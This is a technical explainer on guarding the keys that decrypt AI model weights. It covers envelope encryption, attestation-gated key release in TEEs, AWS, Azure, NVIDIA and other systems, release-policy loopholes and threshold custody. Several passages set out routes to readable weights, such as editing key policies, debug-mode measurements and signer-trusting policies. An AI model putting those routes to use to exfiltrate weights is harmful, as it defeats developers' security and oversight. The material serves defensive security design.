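# Attestation-gated key release and threshold custody of model weight keys

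## How model weights are encrypted, and who can reach the key

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that its training produces. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that the largest models in mid-2025 had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights. Developers store the weights in very large files. Anyone who copies those files can run the model with suitable hardware and a comparatively short description of its architecture, free of the developer's monitoring and usage rules, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Developers usually protect the files with encryption, which makes them useless without a secret key. The encrypted files can then sit in ordinary storage, and their protection depends on who can reach the key.

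Attestation-gated key release and threshold custody are two ways to guard the key that decrypts a model's weights. In the first, a service holds the key and releases it only to software whose identity the underlying hardware has certified. In the second, several people or organisations each hold a piece of the key, or a vote over its use, and a minimum number of them must act together. Both methods make theft harder, and a designer can combine them. A more demanding question is whether any arrangement prevents every single party, including the developer, from obtaining readable weights alone.

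### Why the weights have to become readable

Encryption works well for data on a disk or a network link, and RAND's guide *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting weights both at rest and in transit and restricting access to authorised staff. But to run the model, processors need the actual values of the weights, because they multiply the input by them at each layer. While the model runs, a complete readable copy of it is therefore in the memory of the machines running it.

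Homomorphic encryption would avoid this, because it permits arithmetic on encrypted numbers. A machine could compute with weights it cannot read and return an encrypted answer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged the technique too immature for the scale and speed that inference (running a trained model) requires. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which fully encrypted inference on a model of about 100 million parameters takes several minutes per forward pass (one trip of the input through the network). A language model needs roughly one forward pass for each word or word-fragment it writes, so a hundred-word reply from that small model would take hours, and the largest models are thousands of times bigger. Even if the technique were fast, its basic form encrypts the answers under the same key as the weights, so whoever can decrypt the answers can also decrypt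 the weights.

Another approach is secure multi-party computation, in which several machines each hold a fragment of the data that reveals nothing by itself and compute the result jointly. Applied to weights, this would keep custody shared while the model runs. Zhu and colleagues consider it hard to scale to large language models because of the communication and computing it requires. So for now, a frontier model's weights are readable while it is in use, and practical schemes try to control where the readable copy appears and which software can access it.

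### One small key for terabytes of files

To protect a model with a trillion two-byte weights, or two terabytes of files, the developer generates a random 256-bit number, the weight key, and encrypts all the files under it with a standard cipher such as AES-256. A second key, the wrapping key, then encrypts the weight key. The developer stores the encrypted ("wrapped") weight key beside the encrypted files and erases the unwrapped original. To run the model, an authorised machine fetches the files and the wrapped key, asks the service that holds the wrapping key to decrypt the weight key, and decrypts the weights in its own memory. Engineers call this envelope encryption, and many technical documents call the weight key the "data encryption key" and the wrapping key the "key encryption key".

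The second layer of encryption is useful because a well-protected device can guard a 32-byte key far more easily than it can process two terabytes of weights, and the wrapping key never has to leave that device. Replacing the wrapping key also requires re-encrypting only the 32-byte weight key, whereas replacing the weight key requires re-encrypting every file. But anyone who has seen the unwrapped weight key can still use it to decrypt any copy of the files, however often the developer changes the wrapping key. The weight key's small size also makes it easier to steal unnoticed. Two terabytes leaving a data centre may set off an alarm, but a 256-bit key fits on a slip of paper as 64 hexadecimal characters.

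Real formats can be finer-grained. The CryptoTensors format of Zhu and colleagues gives each tensor (a block of weights) its own random key and wraps all of those keys under one master key. A digitally signed header holds the wrapped keys and the access rules. The header is unencrypted so that existing software can locate each tensor, but this also lets anyone with the file see the tensors' names and shapes. The threat model assumes that the adversary has the whole file and that the key broker, the service that decides whether to release the key, is trustworthy. Protecting the broker is outside the paper's scope.

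Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the same shift from the attacker's side. Once a key management service holds the key and will only perform set operations with it, an attacker no longer needs to know the key, only to have permission to use it. A party can thus get readable weights by obtaining the weight key and the encrypted files, by getting the service to unwrap the key for it, or by finding an unencrypted copy.

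### The hardware terms

A **hardware security module (HSM)** is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them internally. An application sends it a wrapped key, and the HSM unwraps it without exposing the wrapping key. HSMs are suited to small cryptographic operations, not to running a model. Some can also require approval from a quorum, meaning a minimum number of named people, before performing an operation.

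A **trusted execution environment (TEE)** runs ordinary software on large amounts of data while shielding the work from the rest of the machine. The processor isolates a region of memory so that even the operating system cannot read it, and disables the debugging tools an administrator could use to look inside. Intel, AMD and Amazon's cloud division all offer versions. Large models run on accelerators such as GPUs, so the protection has to extend to those chips too. Nvidia's H100 was an early accelerator with built-in support for this. The weights are readable inside a TEE, but in principle only by the program running there.

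A **measurement** is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the software loaded into the TEE. Changing a single byte of the software produces a completely different fingerprint. An **attestation** is a statement of the TEE's measurement and configuration, signed with a key built into the hardware. A key broker has a release policy that lists which workloads may have the weight key. It can compare an attestation with this policy and send the key only if they match.

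A measurement identifies a program, but it isn't a check on what the program does. If an engineer writes a program that loads the weights into a TEE and then copies them to a disk, its attestation will still be genuine. The broker will release the key to that program if the release policy lists its measurement, and every component will have worked as designed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party with a stake to be able to audit the source code of the enclave (another name for a TEE) and then check that the compiled program came from that source.

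### The parties

Pattern Labs and Anthropic analyse inference with three parties in mind: the model owner, the owner of the data that users submit, and the compute provider. The list for weight custody leaves out users, because sending prompts and receiving answers gives them no access to the weight files. It adds several other parties, some of whom never handle the model.

| Party | What it controls | What it might do alone, absent special safeguards |
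|---|---|---|
| Developer | The original weights, its own cloud accounts, usually the release policy | Read copies left from training, or authorise itself to use the key |
| Cloud operator | Host machines, storage and network, often the key service as well | Copy the encrypted files and read the memory of machines without a TEE |
| Chip maker | The hardware design and the root keys behind attestations | Vouch for a fake TEE, though it would still need the encrypted files |
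| Key-service operator | The HSMs and software that hold the wrapping key | Unwrap the weight key outside the rules, if its design permits that |
| Outside custodian | A share of a key, or a vote in a quorum | Withhold consent |
| Government | Legal or physical power over parties within its reach | Whatever the parties it can compel could do between them |

One organisation may fill several rows. A cloud company that also runs the key service and designs its own chips fills three, and a developer that runs its own key service fills two. Counting companies therefore gives a better idea of how widely a scheme spreads control than counting components.

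### The single-party test

A party can **decrypt on demand** if it can obtain readable weights whenever it chooses, without any other party's agreement. Using a model through a chat window does not count, because the user gets answers and never the weights. The power to switch a model off does not count either, since an outside custodian who refuses to cooperate may be able to stop a model from running without being able to read its weights. A developer that must ask two custodians every time it wants the weight key cannot decrypt on demand, but if it keeps a copy of the key after receiving it once, it can do so from then on, even if the custodians later change their minds.

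Any arrangement can be tested by asking what each party could do alone, by choice or under compulsion. The table doesn't list thieves separately because a burglar or hacker who takes over a party gains only that party's powers. A party under legal orders can likewise surrender only what it can reach. Governments complicate the test because one government may be able to compel several parties at once. A scheme that requires two companies to act together may stop either company alone but still fail against the state if both answer to the same courts. Every scheme also fails if enough of its members collude, so one that passes the test can still carry considerable risk.

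A rule that stops every individual employee from decrypting the weights may not stop the company. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a developer's administrator account on Amazon's cloud, finds the encrypted weights in storage, identifies the key that protects them, edits the key's policy to add their own access, and decrypts the weights. An administrator who seemed honest could do the same with the same account. Requiring a second person to approve policy changes would stop either of them, but not the company, whose management can instruct both approvers, replace them, or abolish the requirement. If the company itself cannot decrypt on demand, however, no employee can do so using the company's powers.

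Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that the owner of a model with dangerous capabilities may wish to keep the weights inaccessible even to itself, from the start of training. They mean models that need one of the upper two of the five security levels RAND defined for weights, which cover attackers up to the most capable states. If the developer cannot access the weights, it has no readable copy for a spy to steal or a corrupt executive to sell. The restriction would be a considerable burden, because developers routinely work on weights directly to fine-tune a model or study its internals, and all of that work would have to move inside TEEs. Any readable copy made before the lockout would also defeat the purpose.

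Government compulsion became a practical concern in 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own employees, and the company disabled both models for every customer (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic attributed the order to a narrow technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards, while a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). The controls ended on 30 June, but the department kept the option of reimposing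 them (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). At the government's request, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to about 20 vetted partners until the Commerce Department cleared a wide release in July (Stan, *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, 2026). All this happened even though Executive Order 14409 of 2 June expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

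These were orders and requests to withhold a model, and Anthropic's account of the June directive mentions no demand for weight files. But they show how quickly a developer may comply with a government's instruction, and a developer that can decrypt on demand could hand over weights just as quickly. The executive order provides for voluntary government "access" to the most capable models for up to 30 days before developers release them to other trusted partners. A bill introduced in Congress on 10 November would make access for the National Security Agency compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The executive order leaves open whether the government would use a model that the developer hosts, which could let the developer keep its custody arrangements intact, or hold its own readable copy of the files.

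## How a key is released to an attested workload

When a developer runs its model on somebody else's servers, the weight key has to reach a machine the developer doesn't control. An encrypted connection protects the key in transit, but the machine's owner can read whatever arrives. With attestation-gated release, the hardware reports which software is running, and the key broker encrypts the weight key so that only that software can decrypt it. NVIDIA publishes a reference design for this exchange, and most other systems follow a similar sequence of steps.

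### The exchange, step by step

Before any server starts in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the developer builds and signs a disk image containing the inference software, encrypts the weights, writes the release policy, and loads the key and the policy into a key management service that includes the key broker. The image is for a confidential virtual machine, a TEE large enough to hold a complete operating system. Because the developer built the image, it can calculate in advance which measurement the hardware should report. The policy lists that value along with the acceptable firmware and settings.

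The server's operator then boots the image with the confidential modes of the CPU and GPU switched on. The processor measures the initial software before any of it runs. If the operator has added a backdoor to the image, the measurement will differ, and software that starts later cannot alter the recorded value. The machine now has access to the encrypted weights but not to the key.

Next, the verifier (the component that checks attestations) sends the machine a nonce, a random number used only once. The hardware must sign a report that includes the nonce. Otherwise, the operator could save a report from a boot with the approved software and present it again later, after replacing the software or after researchers had found a vulnerability in the firmware. An old report contains an old nonce, so the verifier rejects it.

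A fresh report is still not enough, because the operator could let a genuine TEE answer the challenge and then intercept the weight key when the broker sends it. To prevent this, the software in the TEE generates a new key pair, keeps the private half in protected memory, and ties the public half to the report. AMD and Intel reports both have a 64-byte field for data that the software chooses. Many public keys are too long for this field, so the software typically fills it with a hash of the public key and the nonce. The hardware's signature then covers the measurement, the nonce and the public key. If the operator substitutes its own public key, the hash no longer matches. If the operator forwards the genuine report and public key unchanged, only the genuine TEE can decrypt the broker's reply.

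The GPU supplies separate evidence, also tied to the nonce, and signs it with a private key that the manufacturer fuses into the chip. According to NVIDIA, no software or firmware ever has access to this key. The verifier needs the GPU's evidence because even a sound CPU TEE could otherwise pass readable weights to a GPU whose confidential mode is off, and the host could read them from the GPU's memory.

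*C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), a design for confidential computing clusters, lists five checks for the verifier: the signing key traces back to the chip maker, the signature is valid, the measurement is on the approved list, the firmware is recent enough, and the nonce is correct. NVIDIA's verifier also rejects machines with disabled security features, revoked certificates or an unapproved GPU state. These checks all depend on the chip maker's honesty and the secrecy of its signing keys.

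If the checks pass, the broker encrypts the weight key to the TEE's public key and sends it through the host, which cannot decrypt it. Software inside the TEE decrypts the weight key with the TEE's private key, reads the encrypted weight files, and decrypts them in protected memory. It starts accepting user requests only after the weights are decrypted.

Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, tested such an exchange on real Intel hardware. The secret was an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a public model. When the researchers altered the application or the boot parameters, the adapter's owner refused to release the key, as intended. After release, their software uses the same bytes whose hash it checked, so replacing the file after the check does not change what the software loads.

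Their strictest policy, however, would have rejected their own cloud server, because Intel's attestation data classed the platform as out of date. They relaxed the rule to accept that status and kept the other checks. A developer that rents machines may face the same choice, and each exception allows more machines to receive the key.

The exchange protects the weights from the operator of the server, but not from a developer that has kept its own copies.

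### How existing systems differ

NVIDIA's design divides the work among several organisations. The model provider defines the approved workload, a platform operator runs the machines, and a key-release authority keeps the reference measurements and configures the key store. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the platform operator should never have the keys or readable weights, and the other parties rely on it only to launch the machines correctly and keep them running. They rely on the key-release authority to enforce the release policy, so a dishonest authority could release the key to its own program.

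NVIDIA also has a version for Kubernetes, which runs containers (packaged programs) across a cluster of machines. This version uses the open-source project Confidential Containers, whose broker software is called Trustee. Red Hat's *Introducing Confidential Containers Trustee* describes Trustee as having one part that checks evidence, one that stores the expected measurements, and one that hands out keys. In the Kubernetes edition of NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, two other programs run inside the TEE. The Confidential Data Hub requests the model key, and the Attestation Agent obtains the nonce and assembles the evidence.

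According to NVIDIA, Trustee by default denies requests from clients without valid TEE evidence. But a genuine TEE running the wrong program can also produce valid evidence, so the model owner should add a policy for its own workload. Commercial services have begun to build on this software. Corvex (2026), an AI infrastructure company, announced early availability of a product that keeps the weight keys with the model's owner until a rented server passes attestation.

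The hardware measures what the virtual machine loads at boot, but the machine may download the container holding the inference program afterwards, so someone could swap the container without changing the measurement. Asad and colleagues propose putting a list of permitted container hashes into the measured part of the system, so that any change to the list changes the measurement. This is strict but laborious, because every update requires a new measurement. It is more convenient to put a public key there instead and have the machine accept any container signed with the matching private key. The attestation then establishes that the holder of the signing key approved the program, but it no longer identifies the program itself.

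In Microsoft's Azure cloud, one service checks the evidence and another releases the key. The workload sends its evidence to Microsoft's attestation service, receives a signed token listing the results, and presents that token to Key Vault, which keeps the key in a hardware security module (HSM). Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)*, in a version from about 2024, states that Key Vault accepts only tokens from Microsoft's own attestation service.

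A token is valid for eight hours, and the sample token in a Microsoft walkthrough has an empty nonce, so a thief could in principle replay a stolen token during that time. But the thief would also need credentials for the release operation, and the released key would be encrypted with the original TEE's public key, so only that TEE could decrypt it.

In the same walkthrough, Azure releases an RSA key. RSA can encrypt only short messages, so for a model this key would serve as the wrapping key. Once it is inside the TEE, the program there can unwrap every weight key wrapped with it, so a developer with several models would do well to use a separate wrapping key for each.

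Amazon's Key Management Service (KMS) keeps the wrapping key and unwraps the weight key itself. The TEE sends KMS the wrapped weight key with its attestation, and KMS returns the weight key encrypted to the TEE's public key. Amazon offers this for Nitro Enclaves, isolated environments on its cloud servers, and for other cloud machines that use its NitroTPM feature.

The customer can write conditions into the key's policy so that KMS decrypts only for particular attestations, but these conditions are optional. If the customer supplies no policy, AWS applies a default that gives the account that owns the key full access to it. An administrator with that access could use KMS to decrypt the weight key from an ordinary computer, without attestation.

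Confidential.ai's C8s lets the key's owner refuse any release. Its broker first checks the platform's measurement, the container's hash and the rule for the requested key. In the default mode, the broker does not have the weight key, so it forwards the request and the attestation to a "deposit service" that the customer runs. The deposit service independently rechecks the hardware evidence. If it approves the release, it encrypts the weight key directly to the workload's public key, so an attacker who controlled the broker would see only ciphertext.

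If a customer's key service cannot encrypt to an arbitrary public key, C8s has a fallback in which the unencrypted weight key passes briefly through the broker's protected memory, where an attacker already inside the broker could copy it. The owner can encrypt the weights before upload or let the platform encrypt them, but the second option gives the platform a readable copy of the weights at the start.

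The customer's power to refuse would be valuable if the customer were someone other than the developer, such as an independent custodian. But the deposit service stores the weight key in readable form, so anyone who runs it and has the encrypted files can decrypt the weights at will. Moving the service to an outside organisation would give another party that ability without removing the developer's own copies.

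| System | Who checks the attestation | Who could get the key without the approved workload |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's reference design | The verifier, under the key-release authority's policy | The model provider, or a dishonest key-release authority |
| Confidential Containers | Trustee | The model's owner, or whoever administers Trustee |
| Azure Secure Key Release | Microsoft's attestation service, then Key Vault | Anyone controlling another workload that meets the policy and has permission to request the key |
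| AWS KMS | KMS itself | Anyone whom the key policy allows to decrypt without attestation |
| C8s, default mode | The broker, then the customer's deposit service | The customer, whose service stores the key |

These systems are specific to a vendor or a software stack. In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released an open standard for the same purpose, the Weight Custody Manifest. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes a protocol much like the one above, in which a model builder signs the conditions for decryption and the broker releases the key only to a workload whose attestation meets them. OPAQUE aims the standard at developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own infrastructure. The builder can also withdraw access later, but erasing a key that a running workload has already received would depend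 on the approved software discarding it when told to.

The standard is a developer preview. Its 91 conformance checks, at all four levels, test the logic of the reference code on synthetic evidence, with made-up root certificates in place of the chip makers' own. The suite skips the cryptographic verification of GPUs, and the public demonstration runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process with a placeholder key. Passing the checks therefore shows that the code follows the specification, but a builder still has to test the machine it plans to use. OPAQUE reports that it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds, but these are the company's own tests.

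### A policy that never names the software

How well a release policy protects a key depends on the conditions the developer writes into it. The sample policy in Microsoft's walkthrough accepts tokens from one of Microsoft's attestation servers if they meet two conditions, neither of which concerns the program that will use the key. The platform type must be "sevsnpvm", meaning a virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP technology. The compliance status must be "azure-compliant-cvm", meaning that Microsoft regards the machine as a properly configured confidential virtual machine.

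Suppose a developer protected its weight key with this policy unchanged, and each of the following workloads had permission to call the release operation.

| Workload requesting the key | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The developer's inference server, in a compliant AMD machine | Released |
| The same server with an extra script that copies the decrypted weights to an ordinary disk | Released |
| A general-purpose Ubuntu machine of the same type, with an administrator logged in | Released |
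| The inference server in a machine protected by Intel's technology | Refused, because the platform type differs |
| The inference server in an ordinary virtual machine | Refused, because it has no TEE attestation |

The policy would thus release the key based on the hardware, whether or not the right program is running. The walkthrough demonstrates something close to the Ubuntu case. The user signs in to the machine, installs an attestation client, and runs a script with administrator rights that requests the key.

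This policy would protect a developer against the cloud's host administrators and anyone who tried to use the key outside a confidential machine. All other protection would depend on ordinary account permissions. An insider who could log in to the approved machine, or give another compliant machine permission to request the key, could get the weights. Microsoft presents the policy as an example of the format, but a developer might copy it and wrongly assume that attestation has tied the key to the developer's software.

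A stricter rule could add a condition requiring an exact value for the virtual machine's launch measurement, which Microsoft's sample token already lists. That measurement covers only what the hardware measured at launch. Software that an administrator installs after boot, like the attestation client in the walkthrough, does not change it, so the approved image would also have to prevent anyone from logging in and adding programs. The policy format in the walkthrough tests only whether values are equal, so a rule such as "this firmware version or any later one" would need a separate entry for each acceptable version.

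### What the protection costs in speed

Attestation happens when a workload starts, and NVIDIA says it adds no delay to individual requests. Encrypting traffic between the CPU and the GPU, and between GPUs, slows the workload as it runs. NVIDIA measured this slowdown on eight-GPU Blackwell Ultra servers running a 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5. Throughput fell by 1.0 to 3.6 percent with long prompts. With short prompts it fell by 2.0 to 7.5 percent, and the largest loss came at 128 simultaneous requests. These are the manufacturer's own figures, obtained with software it had helped to adapt.

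Asad and Grunseid (2026) report a similar range in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They also have an interest in the result, since they work for the company behind C8s. They compared confidential and normal runs on the same server and found a performance loss of about 1 to 3 percent with well-configured software. With unmodified software, the loss was 30 to 40 percent in some configurations.

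The gap comes largely from how the CPU gives the GPU its work. Each instruction to start a computation took about 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode. In a synthetic test with about 181 such instructions per step of text generation, sending them one at a time made the confidential run 2.4 times slower than the normal one. Recording the whole step in advance and launching it as a single unit reduced the slowdown to 4 percent. The study excludes attestation and startup time. Data reached each GPU at roughly 10 gigabytes per second in confidential mode, so filling the 183 gigabytes of memory on one of these GPUs would take at least 18 seconds.

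An older chip did worse in a test by people who don't sell the hardware. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), of Mozilla's Anonym, tested a single H100 rented from Google's cloud in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They report throughput gaps of 17.7 percent for a small model and 21.1 percent for a larger one, but they divide by the speed of the confidential run. Measured against normal operation, the losses are about 15 and 17.5 percent. The wait for the first word of an answer grew by 22 and 28 percent. They didn't investigate whether the older chip or the software was the cause. *EnclaveX* (2026) found on the H200, the H100's successor, that the penalty shrinks as prompts get longer and the server handles more requests at once.

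These overheads are unlikely to decide whether a developer adopts attestation-gated release for inference. The overhead is higher for training. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 10 to 13 percent on eight GPUs, all of it from encrypting the data that the GPUs exchange. Pattern Labs and Anthropic have proposed keeping dangerous models inaccessible to their own developer from the start of training, which would bring this higher overhead to a company's largest computing jobs. Asad and Grunseid tested a single server, while training a frontier model takes many, so their figure leaves out any overhead from protecting traffic between servers.

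### What a successful release proves

Assuming the chip maker's signatures are sound, a key release under a well-written policy establishes that genuine hardware loaded software with an approved measurement, and that only this running copy could open the key. This identifies the software but is far from guaranteeing that it behaves well, as NVIDIA's own list of threats shows.

NVIDIA claims protection against a host administrator who reads the machine's memory, an attacker who takes unencrypted weights from a disk, theft of keys from where virtual machines normally keep secrets, and standard debugging tools. It excludes a malicious image from the model provider, flaws in the inference code, logging of user data by the application, a compromised attestation or key-release administrator, side channels (which reveal secrets through effects such as timing), and physical attacks. Corvex, by contrast,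 advertises its hardware-based protection of weights as "a certainty".

NVIDIA's first exclusion affects users, who might send private data to a dishonest program. It also affects custody of the weights, because a developer that chooses the approved image can choose one that copies the weights out. The source-code audit that Pattern Labs and Anthropic want could reveal such an image. NVIDIA suggests that most parties can agree on signed software and measurements without unrestricted access to each other's code, and reserves source review, outside audits and reproducible builds for high-assurance deployments. A scheme meant to keep weights from their own developer would need those extra checks.

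Even an honest developer's inference code may contain bugs. The server has to process text from strangers, and a bug could let one of them take control of it after it has received the key. The attacker could then read the weights from inside the TEE. Repeating the attestation would not reveal the intrusion if it checked only the launch measurement, which records what the machine loaded at the start. C8s, for example, re-attests workloads whenever they renew their certificates. This catches outdated firmware and measurements that the operator has since revoked, but a hijacked server would still present the measurement of the approved program.

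Physical attacks and side channels bypass the release process. According to Help Net Security, if someone extracts a signing key from a chip, the verifier cannot distinguish a report forged with it from a genuine one. Asad and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their threat model and trust whoever houses the machine not to attempt them, although in a public cloud that is usually the same company whose software they distrust.

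NVIDIA also excludes denial of service, since an operator can always switch off the machine or block the network. This interrupts use of the model but doesn't expose the weights. A compromised key-release administrator is far more dangerous, because they could add one measurement to the approved list and have the broker deliver the weight key to a program written to copy the weights. The evidence would be genuine and would match at every step.

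## Who can change the release rule

A compromised key-release administrator can defeat the release policy, and so can anyone else who can edit it. Anyone who can get a weight-copying program accepted without an edit can defeat it too, for instance by signing the program with a key that the policy trusts. In the usual design, the developer can both edit the policy and get such a program accepted, because it owns the cloud account that holds the wrapping key and also builds and signs the inference software.

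### Editing the policy on AWS

Amazon's KMS attaches a policy to every key. Nobody, including the account's root user (its most powerful login), has access unless that policy, a grant (a separate permission for one user or program) or an account-level rule allows it. But the default policy has a single statement, which gives the owning account full access. According to AWS's *Default key policy*, this statement alone gives no individual access, but it lets the account's administrators grant access through IAM policies, which are attached to users and programs instead of to keys.

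Adding a rule that lets an attested enclave decrypt does little while the account-wide rule remains. KMS accepts a request if some rule permits it and none forbids it, so the account-wide rule can still let someone else decrypt. Anjuna's *Updating the KMS policy to authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves*, a guide from a company that sells confidential-computing software, warns that any IAM administrator in the account could write a policy that bypasses the attestation condition.

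The guide also has the reader first test the exchange with a rule that accepts an image measurement of all zeros, the value a Nitro enclave reports in debug mode. If a developer forgot to remove that rule before production, KMS would give the key to any program in a debug-mode enclave on a server with the right role.

When a key is created in the AWS web console, key users can decrypt with it but key administrators cannot. However, administrators can change the key's policy and create grants, and AWS warns that this lets them give themselves permissions the policy withholds. People who manage a key's tags and aliases can also affect who has access. Customers can replicate a multi-Region key to other AWS regions. AWS applies each policy only within its own region, so an administrator with the right to replicate the key could create a copy under a looser policy.

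An administrator replaces a policy by calling PutKeyPolicy. KMS first checks that the new policy would let the same caller change it again, which prevents accidental lockouts. AWS's *PutKeyPolicy* describes a setting that skips this check, for customers who intend to give up the power to edit the policy. A developer could lock itself out by skipping the check and setting a policy that permits only decryption for one measurement, with no account-wide statement or administrators. It would have to revoke existing grants first, because they work independently of the policy. It should also let KMS generate the wrapping key, because a developer that imported its own key could have kept a copy.

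AWS Support can restore access to a key that the customer can no longer manage, which weakens this lock. AWS gives the example of a key policy that allows access to only one user, who is then deleted, so the customer must contact AWS Support to regain access. According to an answer in the AWS community forum thread *Unable to delete the KMS Customer managed keys*, the customer creates a user whose name includes the key's identifier, AWS phones the number on the account with a one-time code, and an internal team confirms that the key is inaccessible before restoring access.

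These checks are meant to confirm that the request comes from the account's owner, but here the owner is the party the lock should stop. AWS presents this recovery route as a way to fix accidental lockouts and might refuse a customer who locked itself out on purpose. Still, the route suggests that AWS can restore access without help from anyone named in the policy, so a government could direct an order at AWS as well as at the developer.

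A developer could lock the policy more firmly by placing the wrapping key in another organisation's account. AWS does not allow PutKeyPolicy calls across accounts, so the developer couldn't edit the policy, but the policy could still let the developer's inference servers decrypt. The call from AWS Support would also go to the other organisation. That organisation could give itself permission to decrypt, but it would still need the wrapped weight key and the encrypted files, which the developer could keep out of its reach. If the two organisations are independent, neither could then get readable weights by editing the policy while acting alone. AWS would remain a special case if it both stored the files and ran the key service.

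### Locking the policy on Azure

Azure release policies are editable by default, but Microsoft's *az keyvault key* documents an option to mark a policy immutable. Once someone sets this flag, nobody can clear it or change the policy "under any circumstances", according to Microsoft's *Update-AzKeyVaultKey*. The sample key in Microsoft's walkthrough, which has a policy that does not specify the software, has the flag off.

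The flag freezes the rule for exporting a key from the vault, but Key Vault can also use a key without exporting it. A caller sends the wrapped weight key, and the vault decrypts it internally and returns the result. This operation involves no attestation, so the release policy doesn't apply. In its walkthrough, Microsoft gives the virtual machine permission only to request a release, but it creates the key with decryption among its permitted operations. An administrator could therefore give an ordinary account the right to decrypt and obtain the weight key.

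In Azure, a senior administrator can easily get permission to change a key's release rule. According to Microsoft's *Provide access to Key Vault keys, certificates, and secrets*, a "Crypto User" can use keys for cryptographic operations, and a "Crypto Officer" can take any action on keys except managing permissions. An "Owner" or "User Access Administrator" can assign these roles to anyone, including themselves.

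A careful developer would create the key without the decrypt and unwrap operations, but anyone with permission to update the key can normally edit the list of permitted operations. That list is separate from the release policy, and Microsoft's descriptions of the immutable flag mention only the policy. Unless a test shows that the flag also freezes the list, it is safest to assume that an administrator can enable decryption later.

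After the release policy is locked, an administrator can still create a new version of the key under the same name with a different policy. This version is a new key, so it can't unwrap anything wrapped under the old one, but software that automatically uses the latest version would wrap the next model's weight key under the new policy. An administrator can also back up the key and restore it to another vault, though Microsoft keeps the backup encrypted and limits restoration to the same subscription and geographical area. The restored key keeps its attributes, so its release policy presumably stays locked, but the copy could survive the deletion of the original. A developer that promises to destroy a key would have to account for every backup.

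A locked policy also depends on whoever issues the attestation token. Each release rule names an authority, the attestation service whose tokens it accepts, and customers can use a private instance of Microsoft's service instead of a shared one. The private instance's policy administrator, whom Microsoft usually expects to be the party relying on the token, writes the rules that determine a token's contents. Microsoft's *az attestation policy* lists a command for replacing those rules.

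Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* indicates that Key Vault may work with any attestation server whose tokens have the right format and whose certificate traces back to the certificate company DigiCert, although another Microsoft page restricts Key Vault to Microsoft's own service. If a locked policy named a server under the developer's control, the developer might be able to issue itself a token with the required claims. An outsider should therefore check which attestation server the policy names as carefully as the measurement.

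Microsoft also has some influence over a locked policy that relies on Azure's compliance status. If Microsoft began to treat a new configuration as compliant, the policy would accept it without an edit.

A locked policy that names an exact measurement will never accept a new image. The developer can list a few approved images in advance, but it can't approve the fix for a bug that nobody has found yet. To update the server to an unlisted image, the developer needs a new wrapping key with a new policy, and the weight key must be re-encrypted under that wrapping key. If the developer does this from its own copy of the weight key, it still has access to the weights despite the lock. If the approved program does it inside the TEE, the program's rule for accepting new keys becomes the release rule, and whoever can satisfy that rule can get the weights.

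### Naming the exact software or its signer

A release policy can identify software by its signer instead of its measurement, as with the containers in a cluster. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* gives examples of both methods for Intel SGX, a type of TEE that protects a single application. One policy accepts any enclave signed with a particular key. Another is described as "signer or enclave" but requires both the signer and the exact measurement, because all the conditions in its list must be true. A third adds a minimum version number.

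AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* covers conditions on PCR0, the measurement of the whole image, or on other recorded values such as the hash of the kernel. Another value, PCR8, records the certificate used to sign the image, so a condition on PCR8 specifies the signer.

The two methods divide the work of an update differently. Suppose version 42 of an inference server fixes a bug in how version 41 reads long requests.

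| Step | Policy names the exact measurement | Policy names the signer |
|---|---|---|
| Build version 42 | Developer's engineers | Developer's engineers |
| Authorise it | A policy editor adds the new measurement | The holder of the signing key signs the image |
| First release of the key | The service finds the measurement on the list | The service recognises the signer, with no edit |
| Retire version 41 | A policy editor removes the old measurement | A policy editor raises the minimum version number |
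| Effect of signing a program that copies the weights | None, until an editor adds its measurement | The service releases the key to it |

Both methods require someone to retire the old version. If the policy still accepts version 41, an attacker with access to the servers can restart it, let it obtain the key, and exploit the bug that version 42 fixed. With a policy that names only the signer, this step is easy to forget because updates work without it. Such a policy also accepts every other program signed with the same signing key, including those the company wrote for other purposes.

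A release rule that accepts any image signed with a particular key is convenient for a company that updates its servers every week, but it gives the signing key nearly the same power as the weight key. Updates would not require a policy change, so an independent custodian who controlled the policy would have no chance to refuse a malicious one. Making the policy immutable would not help, because the malicious image would already satisfy it. Requiring a minimum version number would not help either, because the signer chooses the number.

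The US government has tried to compel a software maker to produce such an image. In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to supply software that would remove the passcode-guessing limits on an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers, so that the FBI could get into it. The phone would run the software only if Apple signed it. Apple contested the order, and the government dropped the case the next month after another party had unlocked the phone, so the courts never settled whether the government could compel Apple to sign.

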